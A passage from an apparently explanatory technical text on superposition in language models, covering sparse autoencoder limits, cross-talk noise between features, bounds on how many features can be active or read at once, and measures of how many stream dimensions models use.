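Some features can't be counted as single directions. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for groups of similar directions in SAE dictionaries for GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. In both models, they found the days of the week and the months of the year each arranged in order around a circle. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for calculations such as finding the day a given number of days after another. Interventions on the circles supported this account.

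A circle takes up two dimensions, but an SAE may use many latents to represent it. Two latents could cover the plane if both were active at once, but the penalty on active latents favours learning many directions around the circle and using one at a time. With $M$ evenly spaced directions, the largest reconstruction error is $\sin(\pi/M)$ times the circle's radius. This error is 43 percent of the radius with 7 directions, 6 percent with 50 and 3 percent with 100. The reconstruction keeps improving as the dictionary grows, even though the circle is only one feature.

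Engels and colleagues propose a form of superposition in which the stream is a sum of many sparse features, each with its own small subspace, and these subspaces are nearly perpendicular. Under this hypothesis, the number of features could still exceed the width, but it would be smaller than the number of latents.

### What the reconstructions miss

The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35 percent of the variance unexplained. Gao and colleagues measured the effect of such errors by replacing GPT-4's stream at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction. On a common measure that compares the result with setting the stream to zero, this preserved 98.2 percent of performance. But GPT-4's predictions were then only as good as those of a model trained with 10 percent as much computation. The second figure is more informative, because setting the stream to zero harms predictions so much that even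 a poor reconstruction scores well on the first measure.

A larger dictionary might not remove the rest of the error. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to their GPT-4 results includes an error term that doesn't shrink as latents are added. It is about 20 percent of the variance with 32 active latents and 16 percent with 512. They suggest that the activations may contain other kinds of structure or unstructured noise. The remaining error could also contain features that the dictionary hasn't learned, in which case the dictionary's size could underestimate the number of features. We can't tell from the size of the error which explanation is right.

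### Directions held near random

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether good SAE scores mean that the latents match real features. They made artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at a time, and gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and number of active latents. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, the reconstructions explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features. The fourth, the kind Gao and colleagues used, recovered 43 percent. The SAEs mainly recovered the most common features.

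This failure shows that a dictionary can reconstruct activations fairly well even when most of its directions are wrong. It is not evidence against superposition, because the data was constructed to have superposition. The artificial features were independent of each other, unlike those in language, but Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would make the problem harder.

They then trained SAEs on real activations while restricting what the SAEs could learn. One version started with random decoder directions and kept each direction's cosine similarity to its starting point at 0.8 or above. These SAEs did nearly as well as ordinary ones. Explained variance was 0.79 against 0.85 in one design, and the score for editing facts in the model's output was 0.73 against 0.72. Automatic ratings of the latents' interpretability were 0.87 against 0.90.

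Even with this restriction, the dictionaries had room to learn a lot. A direction that must keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that point. That is a large move towards a chosen feature, because two random directions in a stream of width 2,304 typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

The gap was wider in a harder test, which used SAEs with completely fixed random directions. Explained variance fell to 0.58, and the fact-editing score was between 0.57 and 0.62. These SAEs still matched ordinary ones in one test of whether a single latent could identify a concept, such as the sentiment of a text. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance. They describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs in general.

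### What a dictionary size can establish

Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a dictionary with infinitely many latents could reconstruct every possible vector using one latent at a time, because it would have a direction for each vector. This would work for any activations, with or without superposition. Reconstructing activations from a large dictionary is therefore weak evidence unless the dictionary does clearly better than the same number of random directions at the same sparsity. By that standard, the gap between 0.58 and 0.85 in explained variance is some evidence that the stream has preferred directions, but not of how many it has. Wang and colleagues likewise say that the success of SAEs is not a direct test of superposition.

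The third step of the overcrowding argument, that signals must share dimensions, holds if the stream carries more than $d$ distinct features. For Gemma-2-2B that means at least 2,305, or about 3 percent of the latents in the larger dictionary. If nine in ten of those latents were splits or artefacts, over 7,000 would remain, about three times the stream's width. Superposition in this stream is therefore plausible but not proven, since 2,304 perpendicular features split into 32 latents each would produce a dictionary of the same size. Grouping similar directions, as Engels and colleagues do, and counting the groups would correct for some of this splitting. A better test would also check that later layers use each feature, because a direction that researchers can label may have no effect on the model's predictions.

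## Interference: what sharing the stream costs

According to the fourth step of the overcrowding argument, signals that share dimensions cause errors when a later layer reads one of them. For a typical component that reads the stream, the size of these errors depends on the stream's width and how many features are active at once, and hardly at all on how many features the model could represent.

### Signal and cross-talk

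Suppose the stream vector is again $x = \sum_j f_j\,w_j$, now with an added remainder $\xi$ that the features don't account for. A component that reads along a direction $v$ receives the dot product $v \cdot x$, which Shi and colleagues split into three parts:

$$v\cdot x \;=\; \underbrace{(v\cdot w_i)\,f_i}_{\text{signal}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{j\ne i}(v\cdot w_j)\,f_j}_{\text{cross-talk}} \;+\; \underbrace{v\cdot \xi}_{\text{residual}}$$

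The cross-talk is the interference from other features. The simplest reader points along the feature's own direction, $v = w_i$. Since $w_i$ has length 1, the signal then equals $f_i$.

Now suppose that $k$ other features are active, each with a value of 1, along random directions. Each one's overlap with the reader averages zero and has a variance of $1/d$. The overlaps are independent, so their variances add up to $k/d$, and the cross-talk has a standard deviation of

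$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{d}}.$$

At GPT-3's width of 12,288, about 123 active features produce noise equal to a tenth of the signal. At a width of 4,096, about 41 active features produce the same noise, and at a width of 768, about 8 do. Inactive features add no noise, so the formula doesn't include their number.

The 16,384-latent dictionary for Gemma-2-2B has about 100 latents active per token, in a stream of width 2,304. If those latents were features of equal size along random directions, the noise would be 0.21. Real features differ in size, so the sum of their squared values replaces $k$. For example, one feature with a value of 10 causes as much noise as 100 features with a value of 1.

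### What the writer count implies

The same formula relates interference to the oversubscription ratio $R$. If every output dimension of every writer carried its own feature along a random direction, and all of these features were active at equal strength, there would be about $Rd$ active features and the variance of the noise would be $Rd/d = R$. In GPT-3, $R$ is 480 after the last layer, so the noise would have 480 times the power of the signal and a standard deviation about 22 times the signal's size, and no reader could pick out a feature.

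If only a fraction $p$ of the features is active, the noise power falls to $pR$. To reduce the noise amplitude to 0.1 in GPT-3 (a power of 0.01), $p$ would have to be about 1 in 48,000, which is again 123 active features.

Neurons are not nearly that sparse. If 7.3 percent of GPT-3's neurons were active, as in Nemotron-H-8B, they would contribute a noise power of about 28, and the heads, which are always active, would contribute another 96. Even at the lowest rate that Cetin and colleagues reached, about 30 active neurons out of 5,632, the neurons alone would produce noise with twice the signal's power. So most outputs in a working model must either be small or combine with others into shared signals.

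### Typical noise and the worst case

The formula $\sqrt{k/d}$ describes a typical reader. Linda Linsefors's post *Some costs of superposition* starts instead from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. In the notation used here, it puts the typical noise from one active feature at $\sqrt{8\ln N/d}$, where $N$ is the number of possible features. For the total noise from $k$ features to stay below 1, $k$ must then be less than

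$$\frac{d}{8\ln N}.$$

With a million features and GPT-3's width, that allows 111 active features.

A commenter objected that the typical overlap between two random directions is $1/\sqrt d$. Without the factor of $\sqrt{8 \ln N}$, the limit becomes $k < d$, or 12,288. Linsefors agreed that the lemma describes the worst case and that, for large $N$, she had probably been wrong to assume typical noise is about as large. Another commenter pointed out that her formula allows only 2.7 active features out of 100 in a space of 100 dimensions, where all 100 could be perpendicular. She accepted this but expected her qualitative claims to hold.

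Linsefors tentatively concluded that the typical case should be used for adding up noise and the worst case for counting how many features fit. That seems broadly right, but the worst case also matters for noise when a model has many readers. Among $N$ readings with normally distributed errors of standard deviation $\sigma$, the largest error is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$. With 123 active features at GPT-3's width, the reading for a typical inactive feature is off by about 0.1, while the largest error among a million such readings is about 0.5, half of what Linsefors's original formula gives. A model that can tolerate a few false readings therefore has much more room than one that needs every reading to be correct.

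Noise also limits precision. If a feature's value ranges from 0 to 1 and the noise is 0.1, a reader can distinguish only about ten levels. As more features become active, the readings become less precise, until they show only whether a feature is present. Linsefors guesses that this is why people can store a model's numbers in fewer bits without much harm, since the noise has already hidden the finer digits. Linsefors doesn't test this guess in the post.

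### Thresholds

A neuron can remove small cross-talk by ignoring weak inputs. If it subtracts 0.2 from its reading and sets negative results to zero, then with noise of 0.1, about 98 percent of inactive features read as exactly zero.

True signals shrink as well. A feature with a value of 1 now reads as 0.8, one with a value of 0.5 reads as 0.3, and anything below 0.2 usually disappears. Multiplying the result by 1.25 restores the first value but leaves the second at 0.375 instead of 0.5. Shi and colleagues describe a trained network from Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim in which 50 neurons apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. Its outputs rise only about 0.81 times as fast as they should.

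*Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (2026) argues that sparsity makes interference quadratically rare, because two independent features that are each active with probability $p$ are both active with probability $p^2$. This holds only if a nonlinear step removes the errors that one feature causes when it is active alone, as in the earlier example of two features sharing one number.

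Even then, the argument applies only to a single pair of features. If each of 16,384 features is active on 0.6 percent of tokens, any given pair is almost never active together, but about 100 features are active on a typical token. A threshold therefore has to handle the sum of their cross-talk.

Some components that read from the stream also cannot use a threshold to filter out interference. An attention head computes the values it copies with a linear map, $W_V$, so any interference in those values passes through to the head's output.

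### Readers that point elsewhere

A neuron can read a feature along a direction different from the feature's own. Suppose $u$ and $v$ are unit vectors with an overlap of 0.3, and a neuron needs the feature along $u$. If its read direction is $u - 0.3v$, it receives nothing from $v$ and 91 percent of the signal from $u$. Scaling the read weights up by about 10 percent restores the signal, but the noise from all other features is then about 5 percent higher than if the neuron read along $u$.

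This is a cheap way to deal with a few troublesome features. The price rises with the number of directions that the reader avoids. Avoiding $m$ random directions multiplies the remaining noise by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-m/d}},$$

which is an increase of 41 percent when $m$ is half the width.

Changing the reader helps much less when all the features are active at once. Shi and colleagues compare linear readers for $N$ independent features of equal variance in $d$ dimensions. If each reader points along its feature's own direction, the total squared error is at least $N(N-d)/d$ times that variance. When the directions are evenly spread, the best linear readers reduce it to $N-d$ times the variance. At $N = 480d$, the error per feature falls from 479 times the variance to just under 1, which is barely better than always guessing the feature's mean.

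That gain is smaller than it looks, because always guessing the average would give an error of 1. In this evenly spread case, the best reader points in the same direction as before and multiplies its reading by $d/N$. This shrinks the signal and the noise equally, so the feature is no easier to distinguish.

### Choosing which features overlap

A model can also reduce errors by giving overlapping directions to features that rarely occur together, as the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues did.

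*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes a similar experiment with two sets of 100 features. On each input, two features were active, both from the same set. The overlaps between sets varied more than those within a set, and some were strongly negative, so a ReLU could remove the errors they caused.

The arrangement works only as long as the features are not active at the same time. If a model gave overlapping directions to cooking features and code features, a program that calculates recipe quantities could activate both and cause errors that neither cooking text nor code causes alone. These errors would barely raise the average loss because such texts are rare.

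### Larger writes

A writer can also make its own signal larger. If one of 123 features has a value of 10 while the rest stay at 1, the noise in reading that feature falls from 10 percent of its signal to 1 percent, but the noise in reading each of the others rises from 10 percent to about 13 percent.

If every writer doubles its output, the ratio of signal to noise stays the same. RMSNorm rescales the stream so that its squared length equals its width $d$, before any learned scaling of the coordinates. A reader along a random direction then receives noise of about 1, however strongly the writers wrote. For a feature to be ten times as large as the noise, it must account for about $100/(d+100)$ of the stream's squared length, which is 0.8 percent at a width of 12,288 and almost 12 percent at a width of 768.

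### Errors across layers

A neuron that misreads a feature writes a slightly wrong output, and later layers add further errors when they read it. If each layer added an independent error of the same size, the total would grow with the square root of the number of layers. After GPT-3's 96 layers, it would be nearly ten times the error from one layer. Linsefors calls this compounding noise the big unknown in whether superposition is worthwhile.

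Networks can be designed to stop the error from growing. Shi and colleagues describe a construction by Hänni and colleagues for networks that compute yes-or-no features. After each layer of computation, another layer rounds the values back towards clean ones, so a calculation with $L$ steps takes $2L$ layers. The published argument is only a proof sketch. A construction by Adler and Shavit avoids accumulated error without the extra rounding layers, but its main result allows only two active inputs at a time. Shi and colleagues caution that training won't necessarily find the weights such constructions need.

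### Interference measured in trained models

*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) finds that in SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, a small open model, latents active together tend to have decoder directions that reinforce each other. The pattern holds across four SAE designs. It is a reason to doubt the random-direction formula's assumption that overlaps are as likely to be negative as positive. SAEs use separate directions for reading and writing, so one can distinguish this reinforcement from cross-talk in the readings.

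The amount of interference depends heavily on whether the overlaps share a sign. At GPT-3's width, 123 active features with random overlaps give noise of 0.1. If each instead overlapped the reader by $+0.01$, about the typical size of a random overlap, their contributions would add up to 1.23, more than the signal. Not all of that would be error, since features that occur together are evidence for each other, and a neuron can subtract any part that stays constant from token to token. Still, $\sqrt{k/d}$ could considerably underestimate the noise from related features.

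In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) tested whether a model needs its overlaps. They inserted an SAE with 65,536 latents, 20 active at a time, halfway through Gemma 2 2B, so that all information had to pass through it. They trained four versions of the SAE, three with a penalty on overlapping decoder directions, and then fine-tuned the model around each one on mathematics problems. The overlaps fell steadily as the penalty increased, while accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, did not change significantly.

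Reducing the overlaps also made it easier to edit one feature without disturbing others. In one example, Miller and colleagues replaced the feature for the name "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua". The model wrote about Aquaman and still solved the problem correctly. They also derived an upper bound on how far an edit's effect can differ from the intended one. This bound is proportional to the average squared overlap. The part from existing features grows in proportion to their number, as the noise power $k/d$ does.

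The experiment shows that much of the overlap in that dictionary was unnecessary for this task, but it provides less evidence about crowded streams. With 20 active features at a width of 2,304, the formula gives noise of only 0.09, so there may have been little accuracy to gain by reducing it. The task was also narrow, and the fine-tuned model could adapt to the new directions.

Interference can also affect the connections between features. If two layers each hold more features than dimensions, the weights connecting those features also share a smaller space, so some pairs of features get connections that serve no purpose. Olah and colleagues call these interference weights. They trained two copies of a toy network with 100 features and 20 dimensions from different random starts. The useful connections were positive in both copies, but the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to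 those in the other.

Earlier work on a real one-layer language model found a similar pattern. That supports the idea that real models have interference weights, although two models could also differ in useful connections. For a feature that detects base64, a way of writing data as text, the apparent interference weights were as large as some of the meaningful ones, so researchers can't remove the noise simply by discarding small weights. Olah and colleagues describe their findings as very preliminary.

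### Interference and the loss of wider models

If interference limits a model's predictions, widening the stream should improve them by a predictable amount. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, tested this with a version of the toy network from Elhage and colleagues. The network compressed up to 10,240 features into 8 to 1,024 dimensions and then reconstructed them. Some features were more common than others, and on average one was active at a time.

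Liu and colleagues controlled superposition through weight decay, which normally shrinks weights towards zero during training. With ordinary weight decay, the network represented roughly as many features as it had dimensions and dropped the rest, so the loss depended on how often the dropped features occurred. With reversed weight decay, which pushed every feature's direction towards length 1, the network represented all the features, and the loss fell roughly in proportion to $1/d$. The fitted exponents were 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89 for three very different distributions of feature frequency. In further tests, the exponent rose above 1 when a few features were much more common than the rest.

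As in the cross-talk formula, this is because squared error depends on the squared overlaps, which average about $1/d$. The loss was also roughly proportional to the average number of active features, as expected if the noise power is $k/d$.

*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies the same kind of toy model and also finds that the loss scales as $1/d$ above a critical width, but finds that it grows there with approximately the square of the number of active features. This could happen if the ReLU removes the errors on inactive features. The remaining loss would then come from the $k$ active features, each with a squared error of about $k/d$, for a total of about $k^2/d$. Below the critical width, the network represents only some of the features, and the loss grows linearly with the number of active features and depends only weakly on width.

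Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models: OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and took its direction from the unembedding. The average squared overlap between tokens roughly followed $1/d$, though with a lot of scatter. They also measured the loss on four datasets and fitted

$$L \;=\; \frac{C}{d^{\,\alpha}} + L_0,$$

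with the same $C$ and $\alpha$ for every model and a separate $L_0$ for each of the 16 combinations of family and dataset. The fitted $\alpha$ was $0.91 \pm 0.04$. By this fit, doubling the width removes about 47 percent of the part of the loss that depends on model size, close to the 50 percent that an exponent of 1 would give.

The agreement is only weak evidence that interference inside the stream causes the loss. Shi and colleagues object that the overlaps were measured between token directions in the unembedding and don't identify the cause of the loss throughout the network. A model with more tokens than dimensions must have overlapping token directions in the unembedding, whatever happens in earlier layers. Random directions also have an average squared overlap of $1/d$, so finding that value doesn't show that the overlaps limit performance.

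Another complication is that wider models also tended to be deeper. Across the four families, the number of parameters grew as about the 2.5th power of width. Since the number of parameters is roughly proportional to depth times the square of width, doubling the width typically came with about 40 percent more layers. The fit can't separate the effects of width and depth. Liu and colleagues recognise this and suggest that the losses from limited width and limited depth may fall at similar rates, but their toy model has no transformer layers, so they can't use it to test that.

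*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) tries to separate the effects of width and depth by fitting one term that falls as $1/d$ and another that falls as one over the number of layers. The Pythia models are consistent with both terms, but the paper treats this evidence as less conclusive than its result for training time because the range of model sizes is limited. It finds further support in other model families.

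The toy model also doesn't explain why a language model would be in superposition, since Liu and colleagues used the reversed weight decay to produce it. Elhage and colleagues' networks learned to share dimensions under squared error, the loss used in the toy model, without reversed weight decay. Linsefors and a co-author are therefore too general when they argue that squared error gives a network no incentive to store more features than it has neurons. Their argument is still a reason to be careful about applying results from these networks to language models, which train on a different loss.

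Shi and colleagues propose a more direct test, checking whether measured interference predicts how the loss changes with width or feature statistics. For example, if two models of the same width had different amounts of interference, the one with more should have a higher loss.

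## How many features can be active at once

The noise level $\sqrt{k/d}$ describes a typical reading on a typical token. Later layers may also have to read features correctly when an unusual combination is active, and keeping every pair of directions well apart doesn't guarantee that they can.

### Separate directions, identical sums

In the earlier example of three directions in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, the stream vector is zero both when all three features are equally active and when none are. This happens even though the directions overlap as little as the Welch bound allows. Shi and colleagues point out that larger values make the error larger. If all three features have a value of 100, a decoder that correctly reads the zero vector as no active features when none are active is wrong by 100 on each of them.

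If features can also be negative, two active features are enough to make the vector ambiguous. Since $w_1 + w_2 = -w_3$, setting the first two features to 1 gives the same vector as setting the third to $-1$.

The same thing can happen in a wide stream. At a width of 4,096, the 4,097 corners of a regular simplex overlap by only 0.00024, but they also add up to zero. The total cross-talk in any reading is at most 0.0024 when ten are active, but it cancels the signal completely when all are active.

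A decoder can recover every combination of up to $k$ features, whatever their values, only if every set of $2k$ feature directions is linearly independent. Otherwise, two different combinations would produce the same vector. A $d$-dimensional space has at most $d$ linearly independent directions, so $k$ can't exceed $d/2$, which is 2,048 at a width of 4,096. The limits for practical decoders are much lower.

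### One fixed linear reader

In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguish between storing features linearly, as a sum of directions, and reading them linearly, with one dot product per feature. They ask how wide a layer must be for fixed read directions $v_1, \dots, v_N$ to recover every feature to within an error $\eta$, for every input with at most $k$ active features and values between $-1$ and $1$.

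Suppose each reader points along its feature's own direction, and no two directions overlap by more than $\eta/k$. Each active feature then adds an error of at most $\eta/k$ to any other feature's reading, so the total is at most $\eta$. The earlier formula for random directions guarantees a set with overlaps this small when

$$d \;\ge\; \frac{4k^2 \ln N}{\eta^2}.$$

The square appears because the permitted overlap shrinks as $1/k$, and the width grows with the inverse square of the overlap.

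An $\eta$ of $\tfrac12$ is just enough to tell an active feature with a value of 1 from an inactive one. With that $\eta$, $d = 4{,}096$ and $N$ equal to one million, the formula allows only four active features. Guha's simple formula for optimised directions would allow 12, and an ideal arrangement that met the Welch bound would allow 32.

This calculation adds up the worst possible overlaps, so a cleverer design might seem able to avoid the square. Garg and colleagues show that it can't do much better, even if readers point in different directions from the features they read. When $k$ is small enough relative to $N$, the width must be at least of order

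$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{N}{k}.$$

Their proof starts with the $N \times N$ table of dot products between readers and feature directions. Its rank is at most $d$, and its diagonal entries are close to 1. A theorem of Alon implies that such a table has a large off-diagonal entry if its rank is too low. Garg and colleagues apply this to every group of about $N/4k$ features, so each group contains a pair with interference above $\eta/k$. By Turán's theorem on graphs, there are enough of these pairs that some reader gets this much interference from each of at least $2k$ features. At least $k$ of these push the reading in the same direction, so an input that activates those $k$ features causes an error above $\eta$.

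The lower bound has no explicit constant, so it doesn't give a number for a width of 4,096, but it shows that the quadratic growth is a property of linear reading rather than of random directions.

The features don't need to be nearly orthogonal either. Garg and colleagues add one large shared vector to every feature direction, which makes the directions almost parallel. They add a second shared vector to every reader. The two shared vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the readers barely respond to what the features have in common. This needs long vectors or extra width, but it means that high similarity between feature directions, like the average of 0.27 among GPT-2 small's token embeddings, doesn't show that later layers would have trouble reading them.

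### Typical combinations

The quadratic bound covers every possible combination of $k$ features, including the $k$ that interfere most with a particular reader. That combination may rarely or never occur in a language model.

Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, fixes one set of active features and then draws the directions at random. The cross-talk in each reading is a sum of $k$ independent terms, so most of it cancels. The chance that it exceeds $\eta$ is at most $2e^{-d\eta^2/2k}$. Adding up this chance over $N$ readings shows that all of them are accurate with probability at least $1-\delta$ when

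$$d \;\ge\; \frac{2k}{\eta^2}\,\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}.$$

The required width now grows in proportion to $k$ rather than $k^2$. With the same numbers as before and a 1 percent chance of failure, a width of 4,096 allows 26 active features. There are about $10^{129}$ ways to choose 26 features from a million, so a linear reader that fails on 1 percent of them still gets an enormous number wrong.

The formula slightly underestimates the limit. In Vompa's simulations, with up to 4,096 features in up to 512 dimensions, a normal approximation closely matched the observed failure rate when failures were rare. Using that approximation here raises the limit from 26 to about 31.

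Vompa's guarantee assumes that the features' directions are unrelated to which features occur together. Training probably breaks this assumption, in ways that could help or hurt. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which could have similar directions and reinforce each other in ordinary text, but a reader must separate them in the phrase "Christmas in July".

### Readers that solve for the active features

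A more powerful reader can use the fact that few features are active. Basis pursuit, a method from compressed sensing, looks at every list of feature values that would produce the observed vector and picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. With suitable directions, this recovers every combination of $k$ features exactly at a width of order

$$k \ln\frac{N}{k}.$$

Garg and colleagues state this classical result without a constant. If we assume a constant of 5, a width of 4,096 allows 87 of a million features to be active at once. A constant of 2 would allow 246, and a constant of 10 would allow 40.

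The table compares the readers for a million features, using an error of one half for the linear ones and a constant of 5 for sparse optimisation. The last column gives the width each formula requires for 100 active features.

| Reader | Guarantee | Active features at $d = 4{,}096$ | Width for 100 active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed linear, random directions | Every combination | 4 | 2.2 million |
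| Fixed linear, random directions | A given combination, with 99% probability | 26 | 15,300 |
| Sparse optimisation | Every combination, exactly | 87 | 4,600 |
| Any decoder | Upper limit for exact recovery | 2,048 | 200 |

The first three rows are sufficient conditions, so a trained model with well-chosen directions could exceed their limits. The last row is a necessary condition, and meeting it doesn't guarantee that a practical decoder exists.

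### What a transformer layer can read

An MLP neuron takes a dot product with the stream and then applies a nonlinear function, so it is much closer to the linear reader than to sparse optimisation. Garg and colleagues prove that adding a bias and an increasing function such as ReLU doesn't remove the nearly quadratic growth for features that are either on or off. If the neuron's output separates on from off, the dot product must already separate them at some threshold. The nonlinearity can still help by a constant factor, as in the example of two features sharing one number.

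This proof doesn't directly cover the gated neurons in most current models, which multiply two readings together. It also requires all million features to be readable, but a single layer doesn't read them all. Llama 3.1 8B has a width of 4,096 and 28,672 read directions in each MLP layer. If each direction had to read a single feature, Vompa's formula would allow 32 active features instead of 26. The gain is small because the formula depends only on the logarithm of the number of readings.

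SAEs for Llama 3 8B models, which also have a width of 4,096, use between 10 and 320 active latents per token. The lower part of that range fits within the typical-case limit, but the upper part is far beyond it. With 80 equally strong features active along random directions, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.14. About 170 of a million inactive features would then have readings above one half, which is about twice the number of active features. With 320 active features, about 37,000 of the million inactive ones would have readings that high.

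These figures don't prove that the layers misread the stream, because active latents may not be separate features of equal strength. A single neuron would also rarely be wrong with 80 features active, since only about one in 6,000 readings of inactive features crosses the threshold.

Several layers together could decode features better than one. In matching pursuit, the decoder repeatedly finds the feature with the strongest reading and subtracts its contribution, which removes the interference from strong features before the decoder looks for weak ones. Vompa finds that this subtraction suits language-model activations, where a few features are much stronger than the rest. The advantage over other decoders is smaller for vision models, whose feature strengths are more even.

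Vompa also cites a proof that transformers can implement related iterative methods. On that basis, Vompa suggests that language models could store features more densely than ordinary SAEs can detect, since a standard SAE encoder reads the stream only once. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Each round of subtraction would also take up layers and neurons that the model could use for other work.

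### The limit in bits

A count of active features also leaves open how much information the stream holds. With unlimited precision, even one number could hold an entire library in its digits, so width alone sets no limit. Shi and colleagues give a bound that includes precision. If each coordinate lies between $-A$ and $A$, and a reader can distinguish values that are at least $s$ apart, the number of distinguishable messages is at most

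$$\left(1 + \frac{2A}{s}\right)^d, \qquad\text{or}\qquad d\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{2A}{s}\right)\ \text{bits}.$$

A residual stream of width 4,096 can hold at most 65,536 bits if each coordinate is stored in 16 bits. If noise left only 21 distinguishable values per coordinate, the maximum would be about 18,000 bits. Specifying which 100 of a million features are active takes about 1,470 bits, well below either limit.

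Running a model at lower precision can lower the upper limit. If a model predicted equally well with every stream coordinate rounded to 8 bits, it would need at most 32,768 bits per position. If 4 bits were enough, the limit would be 16,384. The model could need far fewer, because a coordinate stored in 4 bits may carry less than 4 bits of useful information.

### How much text fits in one vector

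Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much information a model can recover from one vector. They froze a language model, placed an adjustable vector before each text, and optimised that vector from scratch until the model could predict the text from it. Llama 3.1 8B could predict 1,568 tokens from one vector with over 99 percent accuracy.

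Token counts exaggerate what the vector contributes, because the model can predict some of the text without it. Kuratov and colleagues therefore also measured how many bits of uncertainty the vector removed. It removed about 4,870 bits for passages from books and about 4,540 for random words, although only 792 tokens of random words fit. The similar totals suggest that the limit is on information rather than text length. They come to about 1.2 bits per coordinate, or 7 percent of the nominal 65,536 bits.

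This limit depends on more than width. Llama 3.2 1B and Pythia 1.4B both have a width of 2,048, but a single vector removed about 2,120 bits of uncertainty in Llama and 790 in Pythia. The experiment measures how much information a particular model can extract from a vector, and the vector may be able to hold more.

The researchers measured this accuracy while giving the model the correct earlier tokens at every step. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *Progressive Cramming* but let the model continue from its own output. Average accuracy at 1,568 tokens fell from 99.96 to about 40 percent, with very large differences between texts. Errors tended to occur in the first two tokens, after which the rest of the output went wrong.

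They then lengthened the text one token at a time until they could no longer reconstruct it perfectly. One vector still held 1,438 tokens on average, or about 4,390 bits, so the original estimate of capacity largely holds under the stricter test.

The model could do little with these vectors besides reproduce the original text. Placing one before a multiple-choice question lowered accuracy even when the original text was also present, and performance on tasks that required written answers fell almost to zero. Blocking attention to the vector in the early layers restored the model's abilities. Tarasov and colleagues conclude that the vectors steer the model into reproducing one text rather than encoding its meaning in a usable form. When they removed layers from a model and briefly retrained it, capacity was lower the fewer layers they kept, which is further evidence that the limit depends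 partly on the model that reads the vector.

These vectors also enter at the bottom of the stream, and the whole network decodes them over hundreds of steps. The figure of a few thousand bits is therefore evidence that one position can hold a lot of information, but a single later layer might not be able to read it all at once.

### Storing features and computing them

All these limits concern features that an earlier layer has already computed. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) shows that computing features takes much more width than storing them. This result is based on how much information the weights can hold. In one of the paper's tasks, each output is true when two particular inputs are both true, and the network's weights must specify which pairs to combine.

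A million possible inputs form about 500 billion pairs, so specifying one pair takes about 39 bits. An MLP layer in Llama 3.1 8B has about 176 million weights, or 2.8 billion bits at 16 bits per weight. Those weights can specify at most about 72 million arbitrary pairs, whatever the width of the stream. A more regular set of pairs could need far fewer bits.

Adler and Shavit use this kind of count to derive a bound that also allows for some errors. A network with a fixed number of layers, $n$ neurons per layer, and a fixed number of bits per weight can compute at most about $n^2/\log n$ such features.

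The bound applies to the layers, not the stream, because it depends on the number of weights and the stream has none. Adding neurons raises the bound even if the stream stays the same width. Widening the stream raises it only because each neuron then has more weights.

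## Measuring how much of the stream trained models use

The last step of the overcrowding argument is the claim that trained models use the stream densely. Several researchers have estimated how many dimensions a model's activations spread over, and their answers differ by a factor of hundreds. For Llama models with 8 billion parameters, whose stream is 4,096 dimensions wide, published values include about 3,600, 40 and 6.7. These values come from different formulas, data and even matrices.

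### From many vectors to one number

Suppose we record the stream vector at one layer for many tokens, subtract the average vector, and stack the results as the rows of a matrix. A singular value decomposition finds perpendicular directions in the stream, ordered by how widely the vectors spread along them. The singular value $\sigma_i$ is proportional to the standard deviation along direction $i$, so $\sigma_i^2$ is proportional to the variance. Researchers call the list of singular values the spectrum.

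Effective rank, which Roy and Vetterli proposed in 2007, treats the singular values as if they were probabilities and takes the exponential of their entropy:

$$p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

If the vectors spread equally over $m$ directions and not at all over the rest, the effective rank is $m$. Some researchers use $\sigma_i^2$ instead of $\sigma_i$ and also call the result effective rank, so the two are called "squared" and "unsquared" effective rank here.

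The participation ratio gives even more weight to the largest values:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \sigma_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^4}.$$

All three formulas describe how the activations spread, whether or not any later layer reads them. To bring in the model's behaviour, researchers can keep only the $n$ directions with the largest singular values, delete the rest of the activation and let the model finish its prediction. The fraction of the loss recovered is then

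$$\frac{\text{loss}_{\text{zero}} - \text{loss}_{n}}{\text{loss}_{\text{zero}} - \text{loss}_{\text{original}}},$$

where $\text{loss}_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss when the whole activation is set to zero.

A different approach uses the Jacobian $J$, the $d \times d$ matrix of derivatives of a late stream vector with respect to an early one. A small change $\delta$ in the early vector changes the late one by approximately $J\delta$. The singular values of $J$ describe how strongly the layers pass on a change in each direction. Researchers can apply the same effective-rank formula to these values, but the result does not measure how activations spread.

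### One spectrum, six answers

Take a stream of width 4,096 in which $\sigma_i = i^{-1/2}$. The second direction has half the variance of the first, the third has a third, and so on. The sums are

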